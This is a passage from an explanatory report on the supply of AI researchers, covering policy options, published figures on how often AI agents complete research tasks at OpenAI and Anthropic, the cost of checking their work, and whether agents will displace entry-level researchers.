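| Return net migration to its apparent 2017 level | 2,520 | Year 1 | 20,300 |
| Cut the leaving rate from 5 to 4.5 percent | 1,100 | Year 1 | 9,100 |

Doubling AI bachelor's degrees has by far the smallest effect. Even if every additional student were new to computing, the effect would only be twice as large. Matching the effect of the 500 doctoral places would take about 29,000 extra AI graduates a year.

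The bachelor's result depends heavily on the 1 percent entry rate, which employers can change. Their willingness to hire and train graduates for research therefore matters more than the number of AI bachelor's degrees. If they hired 2 percent of the 121,000 AI software bachelor's graduates into research, they would gain about 1,200 more researchers a year without any new degree programmes.

Migration works quickly because another country has already paid for the training. For the same reason, it adds nothing to the world total, apart from any gain from people moving to places where they can do better work. Extra doctoral places add to the total wherever the graduates end up. Keeping more people in research also has a large effect, but no survey used here measures how many leave, so the 5 percent leaving rate is a guess. If the true rate is 10 percent, all the ten-year gains from new entrants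 shrink, because more of those entrants leave.

The calculation's biggest weakness is that it assumes a job for every additional researcher. If companies and universities don't create more jobs, extra graduates will only increase competition for them. AI systems that do research tasks could change the number of jobs more than any of the policies in the table.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, gives unusually detailed figures on how the company's researchers use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the main results.

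| Research tasks that agents completed without help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers chose which tasks to give to agents, and the mix changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what agents are good at. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

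Researchers have to check agents' work, so a success rate of 46 percent saves them less than 46 percent of their time. Suppose a researcher delegates ten tasks that would each take three hours, and needs half an hour to check each result. At October's rate, the agents save 13.8 hours of work and the checking takes five, so the researcher gains 8.8 hours out of 30. At March's rate, the gain would have been only 1.9 hours. In this example, doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved, which may help to explain why the use of agents has grown so fast.

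In October, OpenAI's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour shifts a day for each researcher, an elevenfold increase. More than two-thirds of researchers averaged at least four agents at once at their daily peak. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are lower, but a university would have to pay the customer prices, and within a few weeks the bill for one such researcher would exceed a typical doctoral student's annual stipend.

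*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* report that over the six months before September, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's AI agents completed successfully. The agents mostly did coding, evaluation, troubleshooting and monitoring, with little high-level planning.

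Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind these figures. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though it didn't base this on a controlled experiment.

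### Fewer juniors, or a shortage of good judgement

New researchers usually begin with bounded tasks such as running an experiment, fixing a data pipeline or testing a variation on someone else's idea. AI agents are improving fastest at this kind of work, so laboratories may have less reason to hire people for it.

OpenAI surveyed 101 people about how they would trade staff for agents. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. For a team of ten, that means the respondent thinks six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without. The question was hypothetical, and the survey took place at a company that makes agents, but the result still doesn't seem encouraging for applicants.

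Young software developers may already be feeling the effect. Stanford HAI reports in its chapter on the economy that employment among US developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20 percent from its 2024 level. Programming isn't research, and AI may not have caused the whole decline. But if the number of people entering AI research also fell by 20 percent, the United States would have about 17,700 fewer researchers after ten years under the earlier assumptions. That loss is roughly 15 times the gain from 500 more doctoral students a year.

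The opposite view is that good judgement becomes more valuable when experiments are easy to run, because somebody still has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether an agent's result is correct. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of poor output. Results can also need a lot of checking after release. On October 7, the day after it released a set of AI-generated mathematics results, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

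Academic scientists also check AI output closely when a task is difficult. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all work for OpenAI or are paid by it. The scientists had signed up for a special ChatGPT plan, so others may behave differently.

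Both effects can happen at once. Suppose a team of ten spends 60 percent of its time on bounded tasks and 40 percent on choosing questions and interpreting results. If the team delegates all the bounded tasks, with October's success rate and the half-hour checks from the earlier example, the same research takes 8.2 people's time.

| Work, measured in full-time people | Without agents | With agents |
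|---|---|---|
| Bounded tasks people still do themselves | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Choosing questions and interpreting results | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Checking agents' work | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 8.2 |

Work that needs judgement rises from 40 to 61 percent of the total. If the laboratory wants to do at least 21 percent more research, it has work for all ten people, and beyond that it needs to hire. AI companies have been expanding fast enough to make this plausible. A university department with a fixed grant budget cannot expand as easily, though it is also less able to pay for agents.

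Total employment could therefore remain steady while entry-level jobs disappear, and this seems the most likely outcome for the next few years. It would create a problem later, because researchers learn to recognise bad experiments partly by running many of them. A laboratory that hires only experienced people depends on someone else to train them. Doctoral programmes would then become more important, since they pay people to spend years learning to choose and judge research problems.

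But human judgement may not stay scarce for long. The researchers OpenAI interviewed said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a new direction often ask AI to suggest what to investigate. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will probably finish around 2033, whereas OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.
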